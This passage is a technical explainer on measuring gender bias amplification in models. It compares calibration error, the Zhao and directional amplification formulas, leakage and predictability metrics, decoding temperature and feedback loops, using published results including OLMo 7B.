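| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.106 | 0.107 | 63.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.111 | 0.111 | 72.7% |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.161 | 0.149 | 60.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 0.267 | 61.7% |

In most uses of calibration, the label is a fact. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 70% of them. Here the label is a stereotype, so "well calibrated" means that the model's confidence matches its rate of agreement with human stereotypes. It doesn't mean that the model is fair, or even that its stereotypes are weak. The ECE would be 0 for a model that chose the stereotypical pronoun every time with complete confidence, and also for a model that gave both pronouns 50% in every sentence, if the second model's nominal choices matched half the labels.

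The labels are also uncertain. Three people and an expert labeled the sentences, and the majority vote decided. The researchers attribute the annotators' moderate agreement, a kappa of 0.51, to rare occupations such as demographer. If the labels were split about evenly between the genders, that kappa corresponds to two annotators agreeing on about 75% of the sentences. GPT-J and Llama, at 71.5% and 72.7%, were therefore not far from the human agreement rate.

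Gender-ECE is a version that Sabir and colleagues introduced to show whether calibration differs between the pronouns. It divides the sentences by the pronoun that the model preferred, calculates an ECE for each group and takes the average:

Gender-ECE = ½ × (ECE where the model chose "him" + ECE where it chose "her")

The two parts are informative, but the average can make a skewed model look better. Gemma seems to have chosen "him" in nearly every GenderLex sentence. The gap between its confidence and its rate of agreement with the human labels was 0.90 where the label was female and 0.06 where it was male. Its few choices of "her" had a smaller error (0.204) than its many choices of "him" (0.330). Gender-ECE gives both groups equal weight, so Gemma's score fell from 0.327 to 0.267, even though its main fault was a strong preference for "him".

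Sabir and colleagues also tried to correct the models' confidence on WinoBias. They fitted an adjustment called beta calibration to 385 sentences with human labels and tested it on 386 others. The calibration error fell to about a third, but by the researchers' measure, the models chose the stereotypical pronoun more often. Agreement with the stereotypes rose from 69.2% to 76.9% for GPT-J and from 61.1% to 76.4% for Qwen. The researchers state that calibration does not reduce bias.

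## What is wrong with the original amplification formula, and what has replaced it?

The Zhao formula can give a negative score to a model that has strengthened a stereotype, and it can give a score of zero when a model has stopped writing "she" for an occupation. Wang and Russakovsky traced such results to three faults: the formula tracks only the gender that the training data favours, does not account for how common each gender is overall, and does not separate the effect of context on gender from the effect of gender on context. Their replacement, the directional formula, suits pronoun completion fairly well. Later metrics, which measure how easily a second model can predict gender, can detect bias that the directional formula misses, but they are harder to apply to a blank with no right answer.

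### It follows only the favoured gender

The Zhao formula ignores any gender whose ratio is not above the 1/|G| cutoff. With two pronouns this loses little, but with three it can lose nearly everything. Here is Wang and Russakovsky's example, with pronouns in place of their abstract groups and an occupation as the context:

| | "he" | "she" | "they" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Model | 40 | 0 | 30 |

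Only "he" exceeds the cutoff of one third, with 40 of 70 uses (0.57). That ratio is the same in both rows, so the amplification is zero even though "she" has disappeared.

Even with two genders, errors of the same size can get very different scores. Suppose an object appears in 40 of 50 photos of men and 10 of 50 photos of women, so its male ratio is 0.80. A model that misses the object in all ten photos of women raises the ratio to 40/40, an amplification of 0.20. A model that wrongly detects the object in the other ten photos of men raises it only to 50/60, an amplification of 0.03. A pronoun test avoids this problem because the tester fixes the number of sentences about each occupation.

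### It ignores how common each gender is

COCO has about 2.5 times as many photos of men as of women. Men appear in 56% of the photos with ovens, so ovens lean male by the Zhao test. But men make up about 71% of the people in COCO, so they appear with ovens less often than they would by chance. A man and an oven occur together in 1.03% of photos, compared with 1.29% if the two were unrelated. The model reduced the male share for ovens by ten percentage points. This strengthened the link between ovens and women, but the Zhao score was −0.10, which indicates reduced bias.

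The same error can affect any context with a ratio between 0.5 and the gender's overall share. In COCO, that range is a male ratio from 0.50 to about 0.71, so some of the 86.6% of objects that Zhao and colleagues found to lean male were probably associated with women.

It can easily happen in text too. Suppose that "he" makes up 70% of the "he" and "she" pronouns in a corpus but only 55% of those for librarians, and that a model writes "he" for 40% of librarians:

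| | "he" | "she" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole corpus | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Share for librarians in the corpus | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Share for librarians in the model | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Change | −0.15 | +0.15 |

The corpus already associated librarians with women, relative to its other text, and the model has strengthened that association. The Zhao test still gives a score of −0.15, which would be read as a reduction in bias, because the corpus share of "he" is 0.55 and the test measures the change in "he" whenever that share is above 0.5.

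### It mixes two directions

In COCO, men's share of keyboard images rose from 0.70 in the training data to 0.83 in the model's predictions. This could happen because the model labels too many keyboard users as men, or because it predicts keyboards too often in photos of men. The Zhao formula can't distinguish the two, since it calculates the second share from predictions of both the object and the gender.

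Wang and Russakovsky separated them by using the true labels. In photos that had a keyboard, the model labelled 78% of the people as men, up from 70%. In photos of men, it predicted keyboards less often than they occurred (0.20% against 0.32%). The fault was therefore in how the model predicted gender, so changing its object recognition would not have fixed it.

They then trained models on photos with the person partly or completely covered:

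| | Person visible | Partly covered | Fully covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao score | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| Context to gender | 0.027 | 0.043 | 0.049 |
| Gender to context | 0.001 | −0.004 | −0.005 |

A model that can't see the person has to guess the gender from the objects, so amplification from context to gender rises. In the other direction it falls, because there is less visible gender to influence the objects. The Zhao score shows only a general increase. (The difference between partial and full covering is within the margin of error.)

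### The directional formula

Wang and Russakovsky's formula gives a separate score for each direction:

score = [1 ÷ (|G| × |O|)] × sum over every g and o of [y × Δ + (1 − y) × (−Δ)]

- G and O are the sets of genders and contexts, as before. The sum covers every pair, including those below the Zhao cutoff.
- y is 1 if P(g,o) > P(g) × P(o) in the training data, meaning that the gender and the context occur together more often than chance predicts. Otherwise y is 0.
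- Δ is the change between the data and the model. From context to gender, it is P(predicted g | o) − P(g | o). From gender to context, it is P(predicted o | g) − P(o | g).
- The factor (1 − y) × (−Δ) reverses the sign for pairs that occur together less often than chance predicts. If such a pair becomes rarer still, the score rises.

For "he" and librarians, y is 0 because 0.55 is below 0.70. Δ is −0.15, so the pair contributes +0.15. For "she", y is 1 and Δ is +0.15, so this pair also contributes +0.15. The average is +0.15, whereas the Zhao formula gave −0.15.

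With only two pronouns, both contribute the same amount unless the occupation's share exactly equals the overall share. A tester therefore only needs to find the pronoun that is more common for an occupation than in the corpus as a whole, and subtract its corpus share for that occupation from its model share.

The two directional scores are not comparable, and Wang and Russakovsky advise comparing scores only within one direction and one dataset. They also recommend confidence intervals, because models that differ only in the random starting point of training can have nearly the same accuracy but very different amplification. Of the 48 fairness papers they checked, 25 had no confidence intervals. Someone testing a finished language model usually can't retrain it, but can at least recalculate the score on random resamples of the test sentences.

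The approach is still in use. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) adapts it to automated scoring of English learners' work by subtracting the gap between groups in the labelled data from the gap in the model's scores.

### Which direction a pronoun blank measures

The prompt "The nurse said that ___ was tired" gives the occupation and the model supplies the pronoun, so the test measures amplification from context to gender. To measure the other direction, the tester gives the pronoun and hides the occupation, as in "She is a ___". Wang and Russakovsky tried both directions with BERT.

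The baseline for the second test is the share of nurses among women, not the share of women among nurses. If 90 of every 1,000 women with a listed occupation in the corpus are nurses, the baseline is 0.09, and a model that gives "nurse" a probability of 0.14 after "She is a" has increased that share by five percentage points. The model's probabilities must cover the same list of occupations as the corpus count.

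Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, calculate probabilities of this kind for general associations. They give a model the words "These words are associated: man and", read its scores for a list of possible next words, such as "math" and "poetry", and apply the softmax to only that list. Their results agree well with human associations, but they don't compare the results with counts from the training text, so the metric measures association rather than amplification. Its probabilities could still be used for the model's half of a directional score.

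*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) does compare a model's predictions with its training text. ClinicalBERT is a version of BERT trained further on hospital notes. Soetan put different descriptions of a patient's race and gender into sentences from the notes and measured the probability the model gave to words such as "refused". Of 32 significant differences from the results for white men, 21 had the opposite sign to the difference in the notes, and Soetan classifies these as bias amplification.

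This is nearly the reverse of the usual meaning. "Refused" was about twice as frequent in notes on Black patients as in notes on white patients, but the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for white men. In the directional formula, a change against the data's association lowers the score. Only the 11 differences with matching signs could be amplification, and Soetan doesn't test whether they grew. The results suggest that the model doesn't simply copy word frequencies from the notes. But 21 of the 32 differences had opposite signs, which is not far from the 16 expected if the signs were unrelated.

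### Where the directional formula falls short

The formula uses the overall share of each gender to decide which pronoun an occupation favours, but it doesn't adjust for a change in the model's own overall share. Suppose a model writes "she" 15 points more often than its corpus does in every occupation. The differences between occupations stay the same, and only the overall skew changes. Each occupation associated with women scores +0.15 and each one associated with men scores −0.15. If a test has 30 occupations associated with women and 10 associated with men, the average is +0.075, which looks like stronger stereotyping. Similarly, the +0.15 for librarians shows a stronger association with women only if the model has not shifted towards "she" in general.

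*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* found such shifts using a logistic regression that estimates separate effects for training stage and occupation. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after the next training stage and 3.14 times after the last. Occupation had a much larger effect, with odds ranging from 0.006 times those for artists among carpenters to 8.21 times among secretaries. The regression separates the general rise from the stereotypes, but it assumes that each stage multiplies the odds equally in every occupation, so it can't show whether the stereotypes grew. That would take a separate effect for each combination of stage and occupation. For a simple pronoun test, subtracting the average change across all occupations before scoring would remove most of the problem.

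Another limitation appears when pronoun and occupation are not associated in the data. Suppose "he" has a 70% share both in the whole corpus and for nurses. Then y is 0 for both pronouns and their changes cancel out, so the score is zero even if the model writes "she" for every nurse. Exact matches are rare in real corpora, but near matches also cause problems. If the share of "he" for nurses is 69%, a large shift towards "she" counts as amplification, but if it is 71%, the same shift counts as a reduction.

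*Men Also Do Laundry* criticizes existing scores for treating each context separately. In imSitu, "unloading" and "indoors" are each associated with men, but the combination is associated with women, because the women are mostly unloading laundry or dishes. The paper's multi-attribute amplification therefore scores combinations of contexts as well as single ones. In text, that might mean counting "nurse" and "army" together.

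*Men Also Do Laundry* averages absolute changes, which is disputed. Wang and Russakovsky had suggested publishing the result for each pair instead, but *Men Also Do Laundry* argues that long lists make it hard to compare models. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, reply that absolute values hide whether bias increased or decreased. They are right about the algebra, since y × |Δ| + (1 − y) × |−Δ| equals |Δ| for any y. For a few dozen occupations, it seems better to publish the full list alongside the signed and absolute averages.

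### Leakage amplification

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) measured bias in image models differently. They trained a separate model, called an attacker, to guess the gender of the person in a photo using only the labels for the objects or activity in it. If the attacker does better than chance, the labels "leak" gender.

They trained one attacker on the true labels and another on the image model's output. The score is the difference in accuracy:

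leakage amplification = accuracy from the model's output − accuracy from the true labels

The image model makes mistakes, which would normally make gender harder to guess. For a fair comparison, the researchers added random errors to the true labels until they were as inaccurate as the model's predictions. These are the attackers' accuracies, in percent, for image models that didn't predict gender themselves:

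| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 67.7 | 53.2 | 68.3 | 54.0 |
| True labels with random errors | 60.5 | 52.9 | 56.5 | 53.2 |
| Model's output | 70.5 | 63.2 | 76.9 | 74.8 |
| Leakage amplification | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |

Chance is 50% because the attackers saw equal numbers of men and women. In the balanced versions, each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and women, yet amplification was as large as before. Wang and colleagues think the models relied on things nobody had labelled. For example, if children appear more often with women, a model may use the presence of children to predict cooking, even when equal numbers of men and women cook in its training photos.

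Part of the gap may arise because the attacker for the model's output received raw scores for every label, while the other attacker received only yes-or-no labels. Raw scores contain more information, so they could reveal more about gender even without any amplification.

Leakage amplification can also disagree with the Zhao score. On COCO, Zhao and colleagues' correction cut the Zhao score nearly in half, but leakage amplification rose slightly, from 12.9 to 13.2. The correction brought the gender ratios closer to those in the training data without making gender harder to guess from the output.

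The result also depends on the attacker. A better attacker might find patterns that a weaker one misses, so Wang and colleagues treat each measured leakage as a lower bound. The difference between two lower bounds, however, isn't a lower bound. On COCO, the attacker's accuracy ranged from 68.5% to 71.0% depending on its size and training data. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) still uses the metric, averaging five runs to reduce randomness.

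### Directional Predictability Amplification

Leakage amplification has no direction. Tokas and colleagues added one in Directional Predictability Amplification (DPA), which they revised in October 2025. From context to gender, it works like this:

1. Train an attacker to predict the true gender from the true context. Its performance is Ψ_D, the bias in the data.
2. Train another to predict the model's choice of gender from the same true context. Its performance is Ψ_M, the bias in the model.
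3. Calculate DPA = (Ψ_M − Ψ_D) ÷ (Ψ_M + Ψ_D).

For the opposite direction, the attackers predict the context from the true gender. As in leakage amplification, the tester first adds random errors to the true labels so that their accuracy matches the model's.

The division keeps the score between −1 and 1 and gives more weight to an increase in bias when the data is nearly unbiased. A rise from 0 to 0.05 scores 1, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 scores about 0.03. Tokas and colleagues also found that the division makes the score less sensitive to the attacker's size.

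However, DPA can cover its full range only if an attacker that merely guesses scores 0. With two equally common genders, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. If Ψ_D is 0.5 and Ψ_M is a perfect 1, DPA is only 0.33. A DPA score therefore means little unless the tester also reports the performance measure.

Tokas and colleagues tested DPA on nine image models trained on a balanced version of imSitu. In the gender-to-context direction, DPA ranked the models in exactly the same order as a separate measure of how strongly gender influenced the predicted activity, while the Zhao and directional formulas gave every model zero. This is good evidence that DPA detects something the older formulas miss. But all nine DPA scores were below 0.004, so the ranking depended on tiny differences.

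Matching the accuracy can reverse the sign of the result. For a model that predicted race from criminal records, the directional formula gave −0.078 in the direction from reoffending to race, while DPA gave +0.063. The model was right about race only 69% of the time. According to Tokas and colleagues, the random errors added to match that accuracy weakened the association in the true labels so much that the model's association looked stronger.

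### Using DPA on pronoun completion

The tester would first have to decide what input the attacker gets. If it gets only the occupation, it doesn't need to be a neural network, because the best strategy is to guess the more common pronoun for each occupation. In the earlier invented corpus, "she" had a share of 90% for nurses, 20% for engineers and 55% for clerks, and the model changed these to 96%, 10% and 40%. If the occupations are equally common, the best attacker is right 75% of the time on the corpus and 82% of the time on the model. DPA is then 0.07 ÷ 1.57, or about 0.04.

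The clerks add to this score even though the model favours "he" for them and the corpus favours "she". DPA measures how predictable the pronoun is, not which pronoun is more likely. A model that reversed every stereotype in its corpus, with 90% "he" for nurses and 80% "she" for engineers, would score zero.

An overall skew toward one pronoun also affects DPA. Suppose "he" makes up 70% of the pronouns for every occupation in a corpus, and a model always writes "he". The attacker's accuracy rises from 0.70 to 1 and DPA is 0.18, though the occupation has no effect on the pronoun in either the corpus or the model's output. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge that DPA treats unequal counts as bias, and they recommend the directional formula where equal counts are unrealistic, as in hiring data. Equal counts seem unrealistic to me in ordinary text too.

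The tester must also convert probabilities into pronouns. It is better to draw each pronoun at random according to its probability, because always choosing the more probable one would turn a 51% preference into a perfectly predictable answer.

Matching the accuracy is harder, since a blank in a template has no right answer. One solution is to hide the pronouns in real sentences from the training text, have the model predict them, and use the original pronouns as the true labels. However, the model may have memorized some of these sentences, which would make its choices match the data more closely than they would on new text.

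With real sentences, the attacker could also read everything around the blank. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, developed a version of this for image captions, hiding the gendered words and training the attacker on the rest of the caption. In one test, they balanced gender against objects such as beds but not against verbs, so that men were more often "laying" and women more often "sitting". DPA and the directional formula showed no bias in the captions, but the measure based on whole captions rose from 0.64 to 0.89 as the imbalance in the verbs grew.

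For pronoun completion, such an attacker could detect stereotypes that involve more than the occupation, but it can't show for which occupations the model exaggerates bias. DPA can't either, because it gives one score for all contexts together. The directional formula is more practical for most pronoun tests because it gives a score for each occupation and needs only ordinary counts.

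## Why would a model exaggerate a ratio it learned?

A model can learn a ratio exactly and still produce an exaggerated one, because its output also depends on the rule that turns probabilities into words. If the rule always picks the more probable pronoun, a learned 70% share of "he" becomes 100% in the output. Some amplification can remain when testers read the probabilities directly. Part of it comes from imperfect learning, and part only looks like amplification because the test sentences differ from the training text. Most of the direct evidence comes from image models, so the size of these effects in language models is less certain.

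### From probabilities to words

Suppose that "he" follows a context 70% of the time in the training text, and that the model gives "he" a share of exactly 70%. At a temperature of T, the software divides every token's score by T before applying the softmax. With two pronouns, the result is

share of "he" = 0.70^(1/T) ÷ (0.70^(1/T) + 0.30^(1/T))

At a temperature of 0.7, 1/T is about 1.43, so the share is 0.601 ÷ (0.601 + 0.179), or 0.77. Lower temperatures push it further towards 1:

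| Rule | Share of "he" | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Read the probabilities, or sample at temperature 1 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Sample at temperature 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Sample at temperature 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Always take the top choice | 1.00 | 0.30 |

One researcher can therefore report amplification of 0 by reading a model's probabilities, while another reports 0.30 for the same model by counting its top choices. The 0 describes what the model learned, and the 0.30 describes what people would read if the software always picked the top choice.

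Many studies use a temperature between 0 and 1. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used 0.7 with three open models, because always taking the top choice could have hidden variation in their answers. That is reasonable for comparing answer formats, but in a comparison with training text it would raise a 70% share to 77%.

Taking the top choice makes sense when accuracy is the goal. Always guessing "he" in this context is right 70% of the time, while guessing "he" at random 70% of the time and "she" otherwise is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

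Top choices exaggerate less when the sentence contains other clues. If names and earlier pronouns settle every case, the model is sure of "he" in 70 sentences out of 100 and sure of "she" in 30, and its top choices reproduce the ratio exactly. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, derived a formula for the cases in between, assuming that the clues for each class follow a bell curve. For a 70% majority, it gives these results:

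| Distance between the two curves | Majority's share of top choices |
|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 73% |
| 1 standard deviation | 83% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 96% |

A template like "The nurse said that ___" has almost no clues besides the occupation, so counting top choices exaggerates a great deal there.

The formula may also help explain why Zhao and colleagues found more amplification in contexts already strongly skewed. At a distance of one standard deviation, a 55% majority grows by 4 points, while a 70% majority grows by 13.

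### How much the decision rule matters

Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, measured amplification in an image model trained on imSitu. The score was 0.097 when calculated from the model's top choices and 0.032 when calculated from its probabilities. They then adjusted the probabilities until the average amplification in them was about zero (−0.005). The score for the top choices was still 0.067, so having to pick one answer seems to account for about two thirds of the original 0.097.

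Zhao and colleagues' COCO model labelled 75.6% of people as men, although only 71.2% were. Wang and Russakovsky used a separate set of photos to find a cutoff at which the model would predict men as often as they occurred. Using this cutoff reduced amplification from 0.040 to 0.001, a larger reduction than the constraint method achieved.

An overall skew can produce most of a Zhao score. About 87% of the COCO objects leaned male, so a general surplus of "man" labels counts as amplification for those objects. If the surplus of 4.4 points were the same for every object, it would alone produce a score of about 0.032. The near-zero average can still hide changes for individual objects.

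The decision rule also affects pronouns in translation. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compared random sampling with beam search, which keeps several promising partial translations and looks for the most probable complete one. In German-to-English translation, sampling produced "she" in 35% of the places where the human translation had it, and beam search in only 4%. However, Roberts and colleagues stopped training the beam-search model early so that both systems would have the same translation score, which may have contributed to the difference.

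Their other results don't have this problem. With fully trained models, beam search and low temperatures increased the share of male pronouns in English and female pronouns in German. "Sie" can mean "she", "they" or "you", so it is more common in German than "er" ("he"). The decision rule favoured the more common pronoun in each language, regardless of gender.

Diffusion language models start from a row of masked positions and fill them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right, so the software must also choose which tokens to keep at each step. With LLaDA, one of these models, the default software draws a token for every masked position but keeps only the most probable draws, so it is more likely to discard a less probable pronoun and draw again later. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found that LLaDA gave a female manager a probability of 66%, but the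 default software wrote one in only 21% of stories.

Discarding improbable draws can't explain this reversal, because it favours whichever gender the model considers more likely. The order of filling also matters, because the software starts with the positions where the model's predictions are most confident, and these early words tended to make a male character more likely. In stories where LLaDA was initially almost evenly split between male and female, the male share was 55% when the software kept one token per step and 80% when it kept four. Across 60 occupations, the log odds of a female character changed 1.8 times as fast in the stories as in the model's initial probabilities. The researchers also used a temperature of 0.5, which contributes to this exaggeration.

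### Imperfectly learned probabilities

The usual training objective doesn't reward exaggeration. It penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If "he" is right 70% of the time and "she" 30%, a model that gives "he" a share q has an average penalty of

−0.70 × ln(q) − 0.30 × ln(1 − q)

The penalty is 0.611 when q is 0.70 and 0.639 when q is 0.80, so the true ratio does better than an exaggerated one.

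The 0.032 that Jia and colleagues found in the probabilities shows that real training doesn't reach this ideal exactly. They noticed that the probabilities became more extreme as the model overfitted, learning details of its training examples that didn't apply to new ones. They suspect overfitting is a main cause but say this needs further study.

Models can also give too much weight to weak clues. Leino and colleagues showed that simple classifiers trained by gradient descent, which is also used to train language models, did this when they had few training examples. If more of the weak clues pointed to one class, the errors added up, and the classifiers predicted that class too often even when both classes were equally common. More training data reduced the problem.

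In text, words like "ward" and "caring" might each be weak evidence for "she". A model that overestimated the strength of each word's evidence would give "she" too high a probability in a sentence about a nurse. Language models have enormous training sets, so this error seems most likely to matter for rare occupations, which have few examples.

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, tested what happens when a misleading clue is easier to recognise than the correct one. They inverted some images so that inversion was associated with one of two object classes. The classifiers learned to recognise inversion before the objects, and they amplified the association most strongly early in training. When the researchers swapped the tasks, so that the classifiers had to predict inversion and the object was the misleading clue, they weakened the association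 early in training.

Amplification also depended on the model's size. It was lowest in moderately sized models and higher in very small models and the largest ones. The very small models probably amplified the association because they could learn only the easy clue.

In a language model, the occupation could be the easy clue. "Nurse" may be a few words before the pronoun, while the name that reveals the nurse's gender is several paragraphs back. A model that doesn't use the name has to rely on the occupation, but this doesn't necessarily distort the average probability. If 90% of nurses in the text are women and the model gives "she" a probability of 90% for every nurse, it hasn't amplified the bias, even though it didn't use the evidence about each individual. Counting top choices, as Hall and colleagues and Leino and colleagues both did, would exaggerate the ratio, because "she" would be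 the top choice for every nurse. Overestimating weak clues, by contrast, distorts the probabilities themselves.

### Test sentences that differ from the training text

The clearest evidence that a mismatch can look like amplification comes from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) generated images for 62 occupations with prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared the gender ratio in these images with the ratio in training images whose captions named the same occupation. At first, the model seemed to amplify the imbalance by 12.57 percentage points.

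59.5% of the training captions stated the person's gender, while the prompts never did. Captions often state gender when it is unexpected. For example, 68% of the captions for female mechanics stated the gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Including these captions made the training data look more balanced than the subset of images whose captions, like the prompts, did not state gender.

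The captions differed in other ways too. "President" could mean the head of a company or a sports organisation in a caption, but the model usually drew someone who looked like a national leader. The researchers therefore tried choosing the captions most similar to the prompts, according to a program that compares the meanings of texts. These are the average results:

| Training captions used for the baseline | Amplification (points) |
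|---|---|
| Random captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only those without gender words | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Most similar and without gender words | 4.35 |

The model and its images were the same in every row, so nearly two thirds of the apparent amplification came from the choice of captions.

Seshadri and colleagues then used the original captions as prompts, and amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure understates amplification because many of the captions specified a gender. Captions without gender words give a fairer measure, and for those amplification was 2.05 points, still statistically different from zero. The model therefore seems to amplify the bias in its training data slightly, but far less than the first comparison suggested.

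The same problem can arise with pronoun templates. Here is an invented corpus with 1,000 sentences in which a pronoun refers to a nurse:

| | Sentences | With "she" | Share of "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender already stated ("a male nurse", a name) | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Gender not stated | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| All | 1,000 | 820 | 82% |

The template "The nurse said that ___" doesn't state the gender, so a model that has learned the corpus perfectly gives "she" a probability of 95%. A tester who compares this with the overall 82% will report 13 points of amplification, although the correct figure is zero. If instead the sentences that state the gender are more one-sided than the rest, the overall baseline will be too high and may hide real amplification.

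To avoid this, the tester can count only training sentences in which nothing before the pronoun reveals the person's gender. Alternatively, the tester can keep the baseline and hide pronouns in real passages, as when measuring DPA, so that the earlier clues remain. Both methods seem worth trying, since each removed much of the apparent amplification in Seshadri and colleagues' experiments.

Earlier pronouns are probably the most common clue that templates leave out. In ordinary text, a nurse may already have been called "she" for several sentences. Kumar and colleagues added a sentence containing another person's pronoun, and even that pronoun predicted the model's choice better than the stereotype did. Depending on the model, 19% to 52% of the template pairs showed an influence that simple repetition of the earlier pronoun couldn't explain. An isolated template removes this influence, so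 its result may differ from the training ratio even if the model has learned ordinary passages well.

### Training on text written by models

A small exaggeration can grow if models learn from other models' output. Suppose a model writes text at a temperature of 0.7, a new model learns perfectly from that text alone, and the process repeats. The share of "he" would rise from 70% to 77%, then to 85%, 92%, 97% and 99%. At a temperature of 1, it would stay at 70%, apart from random variation.

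Real training sets also include text by people, which limits the drift. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved an upper limit under certain assumptions, including that the error from each round of training doesn't grow:

maximum amplification = initial error × (new human examples + new model examples) ÷ new human examples

If the initial error is 2 points and models produce 80% of the new examples, amplification can't exceed 10 points, however many rounds there are.

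They also tested this on imSitu, using activities in which women made up about 70% of the people. The first model labelled 90% of the people as women. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when models labelled 80% of the new photos, and 95% when they labelled half. These models always picked their top choice. Most of the increase happened in the first round.

Recent experiments with text are less conclusive. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small Qwen model on biographies it had written and measured how differently it recognised men's and women's occupations. The gap score rose from 13.18 to 19.38 over five rounds when the model wrote each biography from the opening words of a real one. When it wrote from a few examples instead, the score reached 18.82 in the second round but fell back to 13.45 by the fifth.

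By then, the second model scored 24.63% on a general knowledge test where guessing gives about 25%, so the smaller gap may only reflect a general loss of ability. Even the first series isn't entirely consistent, because the model's preference for gender-stereotyped sentences fell from 57.81% to 55.63%. The experiments didn't measure pronoun ratios.

In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) repeatedly fed a Gemma model's instructions back to it as prompts and counted how many of the gendered instructions paired an occupation with the stereotypical pronoun. Over three generations, this share rose from 20% to 34% in the set that started with the least bias, but stayed at about 54% in the set that started with the most. The bias seems to have moved towards the model's usual level rather than growing endlessly.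 Each set began with only 50 instructions, so the starting percentages are imprecise. And because the model wasn't retrained, the experiment can't show whether a new model would learn a more extreme ratio.

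## Do language models amplify the gender ratios of their training text?

The best evidence comes from one model, OLMo 7B, and it is mixed. Before instruction tuning, the model wrote about women even less often than its training text did, but the method used to count the text could explain some or all of the difference. After tuning, it wrote about women far more often than the text did. Few other studies have both a model's output and counts from its training text. The FitBERT comparison with Wikipedia comes closest to a pronoun test.

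### The base model

*How far can bias go?* compares OLMo 7B with Dolma, the public collection of text it was trained on. The researchers gave the base model (the version without instruction tuning) 23 sentence openings for each of 220 occupations. Thirteen were neutral, such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]", and the others described the worker as either good or bad at the job. The model continued each opening 50 times under each of four sampling settings. The base model and two tuned versions together produced more than 3 million texts.

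The models wrote free text instead of filling in a blank in a sentence. The researchers classified each text as a whole, so a story about a plumber of unstated gender who visits a woman counts as female.

Only 28 of the 220 occupations leaned female in the Dolma sample. Homemaker had the highest female share, at 84.8%. Women's share was on average 8.5 percentage points lower in the base model's texts than in the sample.

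The researchers also calculated a stereotype score, the average distance of an occupation from an even split:

score = average over occupations of |women's share − 0.5|

| | Stereotype score | Equivalent split | Average change in women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 0.25 | 75 to 25 | |
| Base model | 0.35 | 85 to 15 | −8.5 points |
| After supervised tuning | 0.21 | 71 to 29 | +10.5 points |
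| Instruct | 0.25 | 75 to 25 | +27.1 points |

The last column is the study's amplification score, which measures only a change in skew.

If women's share had fallen by 8.5 points in every occupation, the average distance from an even split could have risen by at most 0.085, but it rose by about 0.10. If both averages cover the same texts, women's share must therefore have risen in some occupations while falling in most. The results by sector fit this, with women's share rising by 2.7 points in cleaning and falling by 14.1 in installation and repair. So the base model was probably both more skewed towards men and somewhat more stereotyped than the text.

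A sector's score can hide skews in its individual occupations, though. Cleaning has a stereotype score of only 0.02 in the training text, although homemaker, one of its four occupations, is 35 percentage points from an even split. Averaging the four occupations' scores would give at least 0.087, so the researchers must have pooled the occupations first, which lets homemakers and janitors cancel each other out.

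A more serious doubt concerns the count itself, which included gendered words that referred to other people. Suppose that these make up 40% of the counted words, and that 40% of them are female. An occupation whose workers are 15% female in the text would then appear to be 25% female:

0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.25

In this example, a model that reproduced the true 15% would be 0.35 away from an even split, while the count would be 0.25 away. These distances equal the two published averages, even though the model has not amplified anything. The real proportions are unknown.

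The sampling settings and the type of prompt together explained less than 3% of the variance in women's share, for the base model and both tuned ones. They could still shift the share enough to matter for amplification, because most of the variance comes from differences between occupations. If occupations had a standard deviation of 20 points, a setting that lowered women's share by 6 points in all of them would still explain less than 2%. The correlation between the base model and the training text was strong in every setting, which is good evidence that the model learned which occupations are more female, but a correlation can't show whether it exaggerated the differences.

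### What tuning changes

Developers turn a base model into an assistant in stages. In supervised tuning, the model learns from example instructions with good answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. OLMo 7B Instruct has had both, and it wrote about women more often than Dolma in every sector:

| Change in women's share (points) | Base | Supervised tuning | Instruct |
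|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Computing and mathematics | −5.7 | +18.5 | +46.6 |
| Administrative support | −3.0 | +16.3 | +37.5 |
| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| Construction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |

In architecture and engineering, women's share rose from about 19% in the training text to 70% in the Instruct model's output. The training text and the Instruct model can still have the same stereotype score of 0.25 because the score doesn't show whether a skew is toward men or women.

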